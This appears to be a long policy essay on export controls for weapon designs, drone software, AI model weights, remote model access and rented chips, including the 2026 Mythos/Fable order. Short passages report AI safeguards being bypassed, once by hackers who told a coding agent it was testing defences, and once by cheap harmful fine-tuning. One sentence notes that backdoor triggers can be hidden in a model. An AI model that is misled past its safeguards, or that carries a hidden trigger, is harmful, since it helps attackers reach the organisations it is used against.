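| 45 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Modifier becomes a provider | Exemption lost |

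Even the last of these derivatives would not have needed an export licence, because its total training compute would have stayed below the rule's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two tests differ so much because they had different purposes. The Commission wanted to determine who should be responsible for a model, so it compared the modifier's work with the original developer's. The US government wanted to restrict exports of the strongest closed models without stopping companies from adapting open-weight ones.

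In the EU it also matters who does the training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later training by the original provider never produces a new model, however much compute it takes. Meta trained the largest version of Code Llama on a trillion additional tokens, half as many as it had used for Llama 2. An outside company that did the same today would become a provider, but if Meta did it, the result would still count as the same model. Anysphere would be well over the threshold for becoming a provider if its estimate for Composer 2 is right.

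Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Merging models takes almost no compute, and a short fine-tune can alter a model's safeguards. The EU guideline makes some allowance for this. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the one-third compute figure is only indicative, and that the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a chain of companies that each add 30 per cent.

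Licences can define derivatives much more broadly. DeepSeek's older model licence included any modified version of the model, as well as any model trained on its outputs to perform similarly. The one-billion-token fine-tune would have been a derivative subject to all the licence's use restrictions, although neither regulator would have treated it as anything new.

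## Controls on weapon designs and production know-how

Governments licensed exports of weapon designs long before they had to decide when a fine-tuned AI model counts as a new one. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover drawings, instruction and software as well as finished weapons, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls decides whether to approve each deal. These regulations were developed for aircraft and missiles whose designs stayed the same for years, whereas drone makers may change their software every few weeks.

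### From a brochure to a factory

Suppose an American company wants a partner in Poland to build its strike drone, which carries software that recognises targets. The company needs permission to share technical data, such as a wiring diagram, with the partner. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item, along with software directly related to the item. The drone's source code therefore counts, and the weights of its trained models almost certainly do too, as part of that software. General engineering principles, public information and basic marketing descriptions do not count, so the company can give the partner a brochure without permission.

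A company also needs approval to provide a defence service, which means helping a foreign person design, make, use or repair a military item, including through training. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this applies even if the company's engineers use only public information. The rule therefore covers tacit knowledge, such as what Polish workers learn from an engineer who spends a month showing them how to align a sensor.

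An ordinary licence to send technical data does not allow production abroad. For that, the company needs one of two agreements defined in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). A technical assistance agreement covers services and the disclosure of data, and it lets the partner assemble drones from kits as long as the partner gets no production rights or manufacturing know-how. A manufacturing licence agreement grants the right to make the drone.

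In the agreement, the company must describe the drone, the know-how and any manufacturing rights. It must also state how long the agreement lasts and where the partner may make and sell the drones, and estimate how many the partner will build. If the drone counts as significant military equipment, the government must notify Congress before approving manufacture abroad.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes some clauses compulsory. The parties must agree not to start, amend or extend the arrangement without the State Department's written approval. The partner also may not pass the data, or any weapon it makes from the data, to another foreign party unless the agreement allows it or the department consents. A Polish factory that used the data to build a drone with Polish workers and materials would still need American consent to sell it outside the agreed territory. The partner's sales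 also go into a yearly report to the department.

Finally, officials check what happens to the weapons. The State Department monitors commercial deals through its Blue Lantern programme, and the Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales through Golden Sentry. Embassy staff may visit a buyer before approval to confirm that it is a real and suitable company, or afterwards to see whether the goods arrived. The most sensitive items get enhanced monitoring, with special storage rules and regular counts by serial number.

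### Software that changes every three weeks

The State Department's approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the agreement. The parties can make minor changes, such as a new delivery schedule, without prior approval and send the department a copy within 30 days. A change to the know-how or the rights needs approval first. If the company retrains its recognition model every three weeks, it produces about 17 versions a year. If a review took 60 days, the company would finish two newer versions before it could ship the one under review.

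Companies can avoid much of this delay by describing the software broadly in the initial agreement, for instance as a model for recognising military vehicles, with all its updates for ten years. How such an agreement would likely apply to an update depends on what the update changes.

| Change | Likely position |
|---|---|
| New training images of the same kinds of vehicle | Already approved |
| A new ability to coordinate attacks by several drones | Needs approval, because it is a new military capability |
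| A Polish university starts labelling images for the partner | Needs approval if the university receives controlled data, because it is a new party |
| The partner receives the training scripts and retrains the model itself | Needs approval, unless the agreement already grants this know-how |

Handing over the training scripts weakens American control the most. As long as the American company does the retraining, every version is a new export that the US government can block. Once the partner has the weights, the tools and its own labelled images, new versions originate in Poland. American law still covers models made from American technical data, but enforcing it requires establishing where a model came from. An inspector with access to the weights could usually recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing it with the original, but this would not work for a distilled model.

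Controls on dual-use software are slightly looser. Under the EAR, an exporter can send bug fixes to the same customer without a new licence, provided the fixes do not add capabilities to the software. Retraining a model to recognise more targets adds capabilities, so this exception is of limited help.

An update could even move a drone into a stricter legal category. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains a Commerce Department rule that took effect in August 2026. Civilian drones that fly for less than three hours, up from 30 minutes, and less than 300 kilometres no longer need an export licence for most destinations, unless they carry certain sensitive sensors. The rule also relaxed controls on related software and technology. But exporters have to consider the military category if anyone has modified a drone for a military customer by adding even one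 feature that a civilian version would not have. A model trained to recognise tanks seems to be such a feature, so installing a small file could change the drone's legal status without any change to the airframe. Anduril and EDGE rely on a similar distinction when they separate Omen's airframe from its military payloads.

### Drone factories and the Missile Technology Control Regime

American rules do little if the buyer can get the same factory from another supplier. Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to coordinate suppliers. It is voluntary and now has 35 partners, each of which applies it through its own law.

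The strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* traces the weight threshold to a Livermore laboratory specialist's estimate that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. It traces the range threshold to the map of Korea, the smallest theatre officials had in mind.

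Partners promise a strong presumption of denial for Category I exports but can make rare exceptions. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* rule out any export of Category I production facilities "until further notice". Exporting a missile factory, unlike exporting a missile, creates another possible supplier. The guidelines also subject design and production technology to as much scrutiny as the equipment itself. Where an export could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, the recipient must promise not to modify or copy the item without consent, or to pass on "replicas" or "derivatives".

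These rules would not have banned Russia's Shahed factory. The Shahed has the range for Category I but only a tenth of the required payload, so it falls into Category II, which includes any complete drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres. Partners decide on Category II exports case by case. Iran is outside the regime, though Russia, the buyer, is a partner. The regime's founders wanted to stop the spread of nuclear-capable missiles rather than cheap drones launched by the hundred.

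The United States has spent years loosening the rules for larger drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces American proposals back to 2017. The regime's partners had not agreed by July 2020, so the first Trump administration decided unilaterally to treat some Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. The Biden administration kept that policy and, in January 2025, made it easier to support trusted partners' missile programmes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* notes that this support excluded complete factories that could make a Category I system independently.

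In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* hoped to make the United States "the premier drone provider" rather than leave the market to Turkey and China. It is unclear how far the change applies to factories. If Washington no longer applies the regime to a drone, the absolute ban on exporting the drone's production line may lapse too. But the announced policy concerned sales of drones, and other partners in the regime could still regard exporting such a factory as forbidden.

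### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers a much wider range of goods. Its 42 member states, which include Russia and Ukraine but not China or Iran, agree on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use items. Each state then makes its own licensing decisions.

Both lists in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) control technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use certain listed items, even if the recipient applies it to something that is not listed. A customer that has bought an item legally needs no separate licence for the minimum information needed to install, run and repair it. The weapons list also covers technology for complete arms factories, even if the machines inside are ordinary. Published software and technology are exempt, so a freely published object-detection network is outside the lists,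 but a version specially modified for a weapon can be on them.

Changing the Wassenaar lists takes consensus, so any member can block an addition. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto kept several new items off the lists, and a growing number of states adopted the controls nationally instead. The EU used its own list, adding quantum computers and very powerful chips in 2025 and more chips and chipmaking equipment in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. In 2024, the United States and its allies considered a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime*. Russia is still a member.

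The arrangement can still make routine changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, but none on autonomy software. The members planned to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, but Russia would have little reason to approve tighter controls on software that its own drone makers want. Countries can change their national lists faster, though suppliers in countries without the new control can then undercut those bound by it.

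### The America First Arms Transfer Strategy

President Trump's executive order of 6 February 2026, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (White House, 2026), treats arms exports mainly as a way to strengthen American industry. It directs officials to use foreign purchases and capital to expand production in the United States, and to give priority to buyers that invest in their own defence, have an important place in American war plans or contribute to American economic security.

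The order set a series of deadlines:

- by 8 March, a task force to coordinate arms sales;
- by 7 April, a plan to reduce the "onerous" process for approving transfers to third parties;
- by 7 May, clear criteria for which weapons, platforms or capabilities need enhanced end-use monitoring;
- by 6 June, a catalogue of weapons that Washington wants allies to buy, and the start of quarterly figures on how quickly the government handles sales and export licences.

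It is unclear how many of these the departments have delivered. The August rule on civilian drones fits the policy, but the Commerce Department had already issued an interim version in January, before the order.

The plan on third-party transfers could matter most for licensed production. At present, the Polish factory in the example would need consent for each sale outside its agreed territory. If officials approved whole groups of countries in advance, the factory could look for customers much more freely, but Washington would lose a chance to object. The order calls for "due consideration to technology security risks" but includes no guidance on how to weigh those risks against speed.

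The order mostly aims to make exports easier, and it has no provision for expanding licensed production or co-production abroad. A factory in Poland would shorten the queue for American-made drones, which is also one of the order's aims, but it would move some of the work out of the United States. Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* objects that the order puts commercial aims above strategic ones. That seems a fair reading of the order's emphasis, although officials still have to apply an older arms transfer policy that includes nonproliferation.

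### Whether to make licensing easier for allies

Supporters of easier licensing argue that American refusals have mostly helped other sellers. A CSIS study points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022, and argues that refusals encouraged drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel. Buyers who go to China also avoid the conditions on use that come with American weapons. The study recommends that Washington help countries such as Japan and Australia build missile factories, partly because allies with strong conventional weapons have less reason to seek nuclear ones.

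In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Embree and Fein (2026) argue that the American arms industry is too small for the threats the country faces, and call for faster licensing and more co-production with allies. Britain and Australia already have a version of this. Since September 2024, approved companies there have been able to exchange many ITAR items with American companies without a licence, though a long list of sensitive technologies remains excluded.

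According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center warned when Washington reinterpreted the MTCR in 2020 that the move would let other countries ignore the restraints too. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had predicted in 2018 that an exception for drones could legitimise one for ballistic and cruise missiles. His prediction has held up fairly well, since some people who welcomed the drone exception now want to extend it to missiles for allies.

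Allies can also pass technology on. Taiwan's Ching Feng ballistic missile, tested in 1978, allegedly drew on American Lance missile technology and Israeli designs. If so, a transfer to one friendly state helped another start a missile programme that Washington had not approved.

The case for selling finished drones is strong wherever Turkey or China offers something similar, because the buyer can go there instead and the United States loses influence by refusing. The case for selling factories and retraining tools is weaker. An ally that becomes unfriendly will eventually run out of American spare parts, but it will keep an experienced workforce and can sell what it makes to whomever it likes. Washington would do better to ease sales of finished drones widely and reserve factories and retraining tools for partners it expects to trust for decades.

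### The Su-27 and the J-11B

Russia misjudged its partner when it licensed the Su-27 fighter to China. The 1996 licence let China build up to 200 at Shenyang as the J-11. The reported price ranges from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. FAS, an American research organisation, divides the lower figure into $650 million for technical documents and $850 million for parts and equipment. China could not re-export the aircraft. *China Clones, Sells Russian Fighter Jets* reports that China also had to use imported Russian engines, radars and avionics. Russia thus licensed the airframe but kept production of the most difficult parts for itself.

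Shenyang flew its first assembled J-11 in December 1998 and had built about 100 by 2003. Airforce Technology reports that Shenyang showed a mock-up of its own version, the J-11B, in 2002, and that China turned down an improved Russian model in 2003. China stopped assembly in 2004 after 105 aircraft, saying that the J-11 no longer met its requirements. In 2007 it presented the J-11B on state television, with Chinese systems in place of many Russian ones.

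China respected the conditions that were easiest to check. It built barely half of the 200 aircraft it was allowed, and it did not export J-11s. The requirement to use Russian parts failed because it bound China only while it was building the Russian version. The licence had given Shenyang's engineers the drawings and several years of practice, which they used to design the J-11B, an aircraft that needed fewer Russian parts. Russia had no court that could enforce any contract terms against copying, and Chinese industry officials maintained that the J-11B was a new aircraft.

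When the Soviet Union stopped sending China technical information on the MiG-21 in the early 1960s, engineers at Shenyang reverse-engineered the missing details from finished aircraft and kits. They also redesigned the air intake because the Soviet documents were incomplete.

Russia's options after 2004 were poor. It could stop sending kits, but China no longer wanted them. It could withhold spare parts for the dozens of fighters it had sold China ready-made, but it would have lost future sales. The National Interest's *Russia's Su-27 Flanker Now Flies for China* argues that Russia did not retaliate because its arms industry depended on Chinese orders. The article is an opinion piece, but its explanation fits what Russia did. Russia protested, signed an intellectual property agreement with China in 2008, and kept selling arms to China.

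Engines gave Russia its best remaining leverage over China. China's WS-10 engine was unreliable for years, as Gilli and Gilli's account of complex weapons would predict, so China kept buying Russian engines for its fighters well into the 2010s. Russia also became more careful about what it sold. In 2015 it agreed to sell China 24 finished Su-35 fighters, without the right to produce them.

Stricter wording would not have saved the Su-27 deal. The MTCR's promise about replicas and derivatives describes the J-11B quite well, but the regime does not cover crewed aircraft, and someone would still have to enforce the promise. The United States can cut off arms sales to a country that seriously breaks its terms, a powerful threat that becomes nearly useless once the country can do without American weapons. A partner could reach that point sooner with autonomy software. China spent many years on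 engines, but a partner with good data might replace a drone's recognition model in months.

### Checking what a drone runs

The J-11B was easy to detect once it flew, because a fighter is hard to hide. An inspector can count airframes and compare serial numbers with delivery records, but even counting can fail in a war. The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2024 that checks were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in weapons under enhanced monitoring in Ukraine. This does not prove that anyone diverted the weapons, but officials could not rule it out from their records.

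Software is much harder to check. Two drones with the same airframe and valid serial-number plates can carry different models, one approved and one not. An inspector would have to connect to each drone, compute a cryptographic fingerprint of its software and compare it with a list of approved versions. If the software were updated every three weeks, the list would grow by 17 entries a year for each type of drone. Changing a single weight also changes the fingerprint, so the check could not distinguish a harmless local adjustment from a forbidden one. After the inspector left, a technician could load another version in minutes.

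Test flights could show inspectors some of what the software does, such as recognising tanks, but they could miss a function with a hidden trigger, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The supplier could also make the onboard computer accept only software with its digital signature. This would stop casual changes, but a partner that builds the drones itself can install a different computer, much as Russian technicians added modems to Gerans.

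The owner may also object to inspections. Reading a drone's software could reveal which targets it confuses and how it copes with jamming, which an army at war would be reluctant to share. American officials could make access a condition of the original deal, and the February order's criteria for enhanced monitoring could include software, because they apply to "capabilities" as well as weapons. But an army that can retrain the model itself has much less reason to accept such inspections than one that depends on the supplier's next update.

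## Export controls on model weights and model access

Weapons rules cover a trained model inside a drone, but no American export control named the weights of general-purpose models until January 2025, when the Commerce Department set out which foreigners could receive them. In June 2026 the department tried to control who could use two particular models over the internet. In November it issued a rule on the chips that foreign companies rent to train and run models, which is the only one of these three measures still in force.

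### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that better models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also predicts large benefits from the same models when they are held by "validated entities operating under secure conditions". The bureau therefore tried to steer the strongest models towards trusted holders abroad instead of keeping them all in the United States.

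The AI Diffusion Framework created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, a new entry on the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), officials used training compute as a stand-in for ability and set the threshold at about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models, so it affected no existing model. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 290 days, and 100,000 would reach it in about 29.

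Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. Officials would presume approval for 18 favoured partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and denial for everyone else. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, and it excluded Poland and Israel.

Companies from the favoured countries could usually skip the application under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. They could keep the weights in a less favoured country, though not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The exporter first had to make sure that the storage site met standards for data protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Ownership mattered more than location, so a French company could have held the weights in Dubai, while an Emirati company would have struggled to get them even for an office in Paris.

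The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies trained abroad. Under a "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreigners make with American technology. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US export controls would have needed American permission to send the weights to another country. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) adds that the rule applied to versions later fine-tuned or compressed.

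Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models that took less training than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. Derivatives of open-weight models had separate thresholds. If open-weight developers had kept catching up, the control would have covered fewer and fewer models. This is sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally capable one.

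If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Because AI companies employ many foreigners, the rule also exempted permanent staff of companies from the United States and the favoured countries.

The main requirements of the AI diffusion rule were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce them and promised to repeal the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it and confirmed that it "has never been enforced". There is therefore no evidence of how well it would have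 kept weights from unauthorised recipients, or of what it would have cost developers.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The 2025 rule covered files of model weights, while the dispute with Anthropic concerned people who used a model on Anthropic's servers without receiving its weights.

Anthropic offered two versions of one underlying model. Thubron explains in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and researchers. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards that refused risky requests or passed them to an older model. A US company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the worry was that users could make the model find unknown software vulnerabilities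 and write working attacks on them. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the warnings to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Anthropic thought the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to the Mythos or Fable models. The requirement applied in every country and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, whereas the 2025 rule had favoured 18 partners and exempted such employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody the same day.

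On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Similarly, another developer released its new models that day to a small group of partners first, after telling officials who they were. It did so at the government's request, without an export order.

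Lutnick told Anthropic in another letter on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either family of models, including for deemed exports. The decision followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The government had some reason to worry about access as well as weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers never held the weights, and they got past the safeguards by telling the model that it was testing defences. But Anthropic could see the activity, which is an advantage of keeping a model on the developer's servers.

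### Whether remote access is an export

The letter of 12 June cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia. This kind of notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, works quickly because it binds one company and does not require a new general rule.

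Mayer Brown found several difficulties with the letter. The department had previously controlled weights or source code, which are files, but the letter treated the model itself as the controlled item. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, but the letter did not specify what that was.

The government's case is weakest on remote access. When a customer in Toronto asks a model a question, text is sent to Toronto but the weights do not move. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a server is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Cloud companies relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau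 did not already have it.

A defender of the letter could reasonably reply that a model differs from an accounting program because its answers may themselves contain something dangerous, such as a working attack on a piece of software. But that would justify controlling some answers, not every use by every foreigner. The power over military intelligence is also too narrow to support the letter, because it covers only particular countries and Canada is not one of them.

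Canada mattered because Legion, the company that sued, is an American firm with Canadian developers, according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built them with Fable 5. It sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports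 that the chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was also worried, more broadly, that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Lutnick lifted the order one week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has become public. American courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, though they sometimes make an exception if the government could easily issue it again. Legion regained access without a judgment on whether using a model from abroad counts as an export.

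### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have not been able to buy the most advanced American chips freely since 2022, but many found they could rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) presents the November rule as a response to this trade.

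Under the rule, a supplier needs an export licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Restricted companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 chips that *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites from TechCrunch.

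At the training speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need almost a year to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Restricted companies would therefore find it hard to train a frontier model without crossing the threshold. Running one is much easier, because the newer H200 has the same processing score but 141 GB of memory, so 750 of them could hold 93 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

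The rule treats linked data centres as one, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading its work over several small sites. It also applies after the chips have arrived. If an operator in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, the bureau treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau will decide each application on its merits. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt if somebody files a report and the restricted company uses the chips for nothing else.

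The rule can apply to model suppliers because of the words "for an entity". Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and provides its model to a Chinese bank. The bank never uses the data centre, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the rule can cover a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (SI is the administration's term for AI, and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries). The data centre and its chip supplier therefore have to ask about their customer's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

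The rule does not restrict the Singaporean developer's model file, but the developer could lose its chips under it. The rule's scope is unclear. An ordinary chatbot subscription might count as providing a model. On a very literal reading, publishing open weights that Chinese companies can download might count too. Officials probably did not intend to cover such publishing, but a cautious data centre may ask its customers about it anyway.

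Besides the control on data centres, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties.

Lawyers have doubts about this rule too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that computing capacity provided as a service was not subject to its regulations, and that Congress has still not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The November rule still has a stronger legal basis than the June letter, because it attaches conditions to a physical product that the bureau already controlled. The idea that an owner "transfers" a chip by finding a new customer for it is weaker. The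 bureau also maintains that this trade has been illegal since 2023 where a restricted company used all or most of a data centre's capacity, and it has told the companies involved to report themselves.

A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets suppliers apply to sell certain chips to China itself. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to American users, and the buyer must screen its own remote customers. So a Chinese company may be able to buy some chips in China with permission, while a foreign data centre needs a licence to rent other chips to it.

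### Which controls on weights remain

| Control | Position in December 2026 | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule | Ended on 19 November 2026 | No general licence requirement |
| The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable | Ended on 30 June 2026 | None, though the department could write another letter |
| Is-informed letters | Available | One developer can suddenly need a licence |
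| Bans on certain destinations, companies and uses | In force | Probably forbid sending unpublished weights to embargoed countries or military intelligence services |
| ITAR | In force | Cover models made for weapons |
| Controls on advanced chips | In force | No control on the file, but limits on the computing needed to train or run models on a large scale |

An American developer could apparently send the weights of its best general-purpose model to a company in Brazil today without an export licence, unless the government intervened. The chips to run the model might need a licence. The Biden administration had planned almost the reverse policy, in which the weights would have faced a presumption of denial.

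According to National Law Review (2026), the bureau kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips despite the repeal, so a controlled chip remains under American jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server.

Control by letter lets officials respond to a danger that no general rule covers, but developers cannot know in advance which model will prompt a letter. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish technical limits in a temporary category of the control list. Developers could then test a model against those limits before release. Officials would have to decide what to measure, and a test of hacking ability would be more relevant to the June dispute than a count of training operations.

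### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control widely useful software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporters needed permission to send it abroad. Browser makers responded by releasing two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most foreigners. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, while a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a couple of parallel computers.

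Strong encryption spread despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon appeared on computers abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also published the source code as a book, which the export rules did not stop, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later edition to rebuild the program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, though the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

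While the controls lasted, millions of people abroad used weak encryption because it came with their browser. The controls delayed these ordinary users more than those who cared most about secrecy, who could get PGP. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

### Guarding weights or counting chips

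Closed weights are easier to guard than encryption was. The mathematics of encryption was public, and a good programmer anywhere could turn it into a working program. A few companies keep the weights of frontier models secret, and a foreign programmer could not recreate them from books or journal articles. Officials who want to stop a transfer need to deal with only a few firms, all of which have lawyers and a great deal to lose.

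The reply is convincing but incomplete, because guarding the file does not stop rivals from developing an equivalent. How long a control stays useful depends on how quickly they do so. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint assessment by the British and American government testing centres of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, two weeks after the Anthropic order ended. On a benchmark of 41 recent browser vulnerabilities, the leading closed models gained the most severe form of control over the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so these results measure what the weights can do rather than what an ordinary customer could obtain.

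Closed models therefore had an advantage worth protecting in the summer of 2026. It may not have lasted long, given how much better Kimi K3.1 Pro was at hacking that October, though that was measured on a different test and closed models kept improving too. Few rivals will wait for a licence, so controls on weights seem likely to protect a lead only for the months until one of them publishes a comparable model.

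Controls on chips avoid some of these problems. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied over the internet, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for moving oversight from the circulation of weights to the hardware that runs them, using chips that can prove what work they are doing. Gomes adds that limits on distribution don't address how easily models can be modified. Qi and colleagues undermined a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service, for less than 20 cents.

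Gomes also argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative pushes users to where nobody can monitor them. One piece of evidence is a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But employees' behaviour is little evidence of how governments or hostile armies respond to export controls. Chip smuggling is more relevant, and it counts against hardware controls as well. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, seven times the threshold in the November rule.

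Chip controls and weight controls also address different dangers. Chip controls can constrain a state that wants to train a frontier model or run thousands of agents, because it needs a quantity of chips that is hard to hide. But a small group that wants one dangerous ability needs only the weights and eight accelerators, which no realistic chip control will keep out of reach. Once such weights leak, chip controls can limit only how much people use them.

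### Whom withholding delays

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers also faces the question of who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this question mathematically, using three groups: capable adversaries, such as hostile states; opportunists, who will misuse only what is easy to get; and defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. If the developer withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders can still look for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or using a foreign rival.

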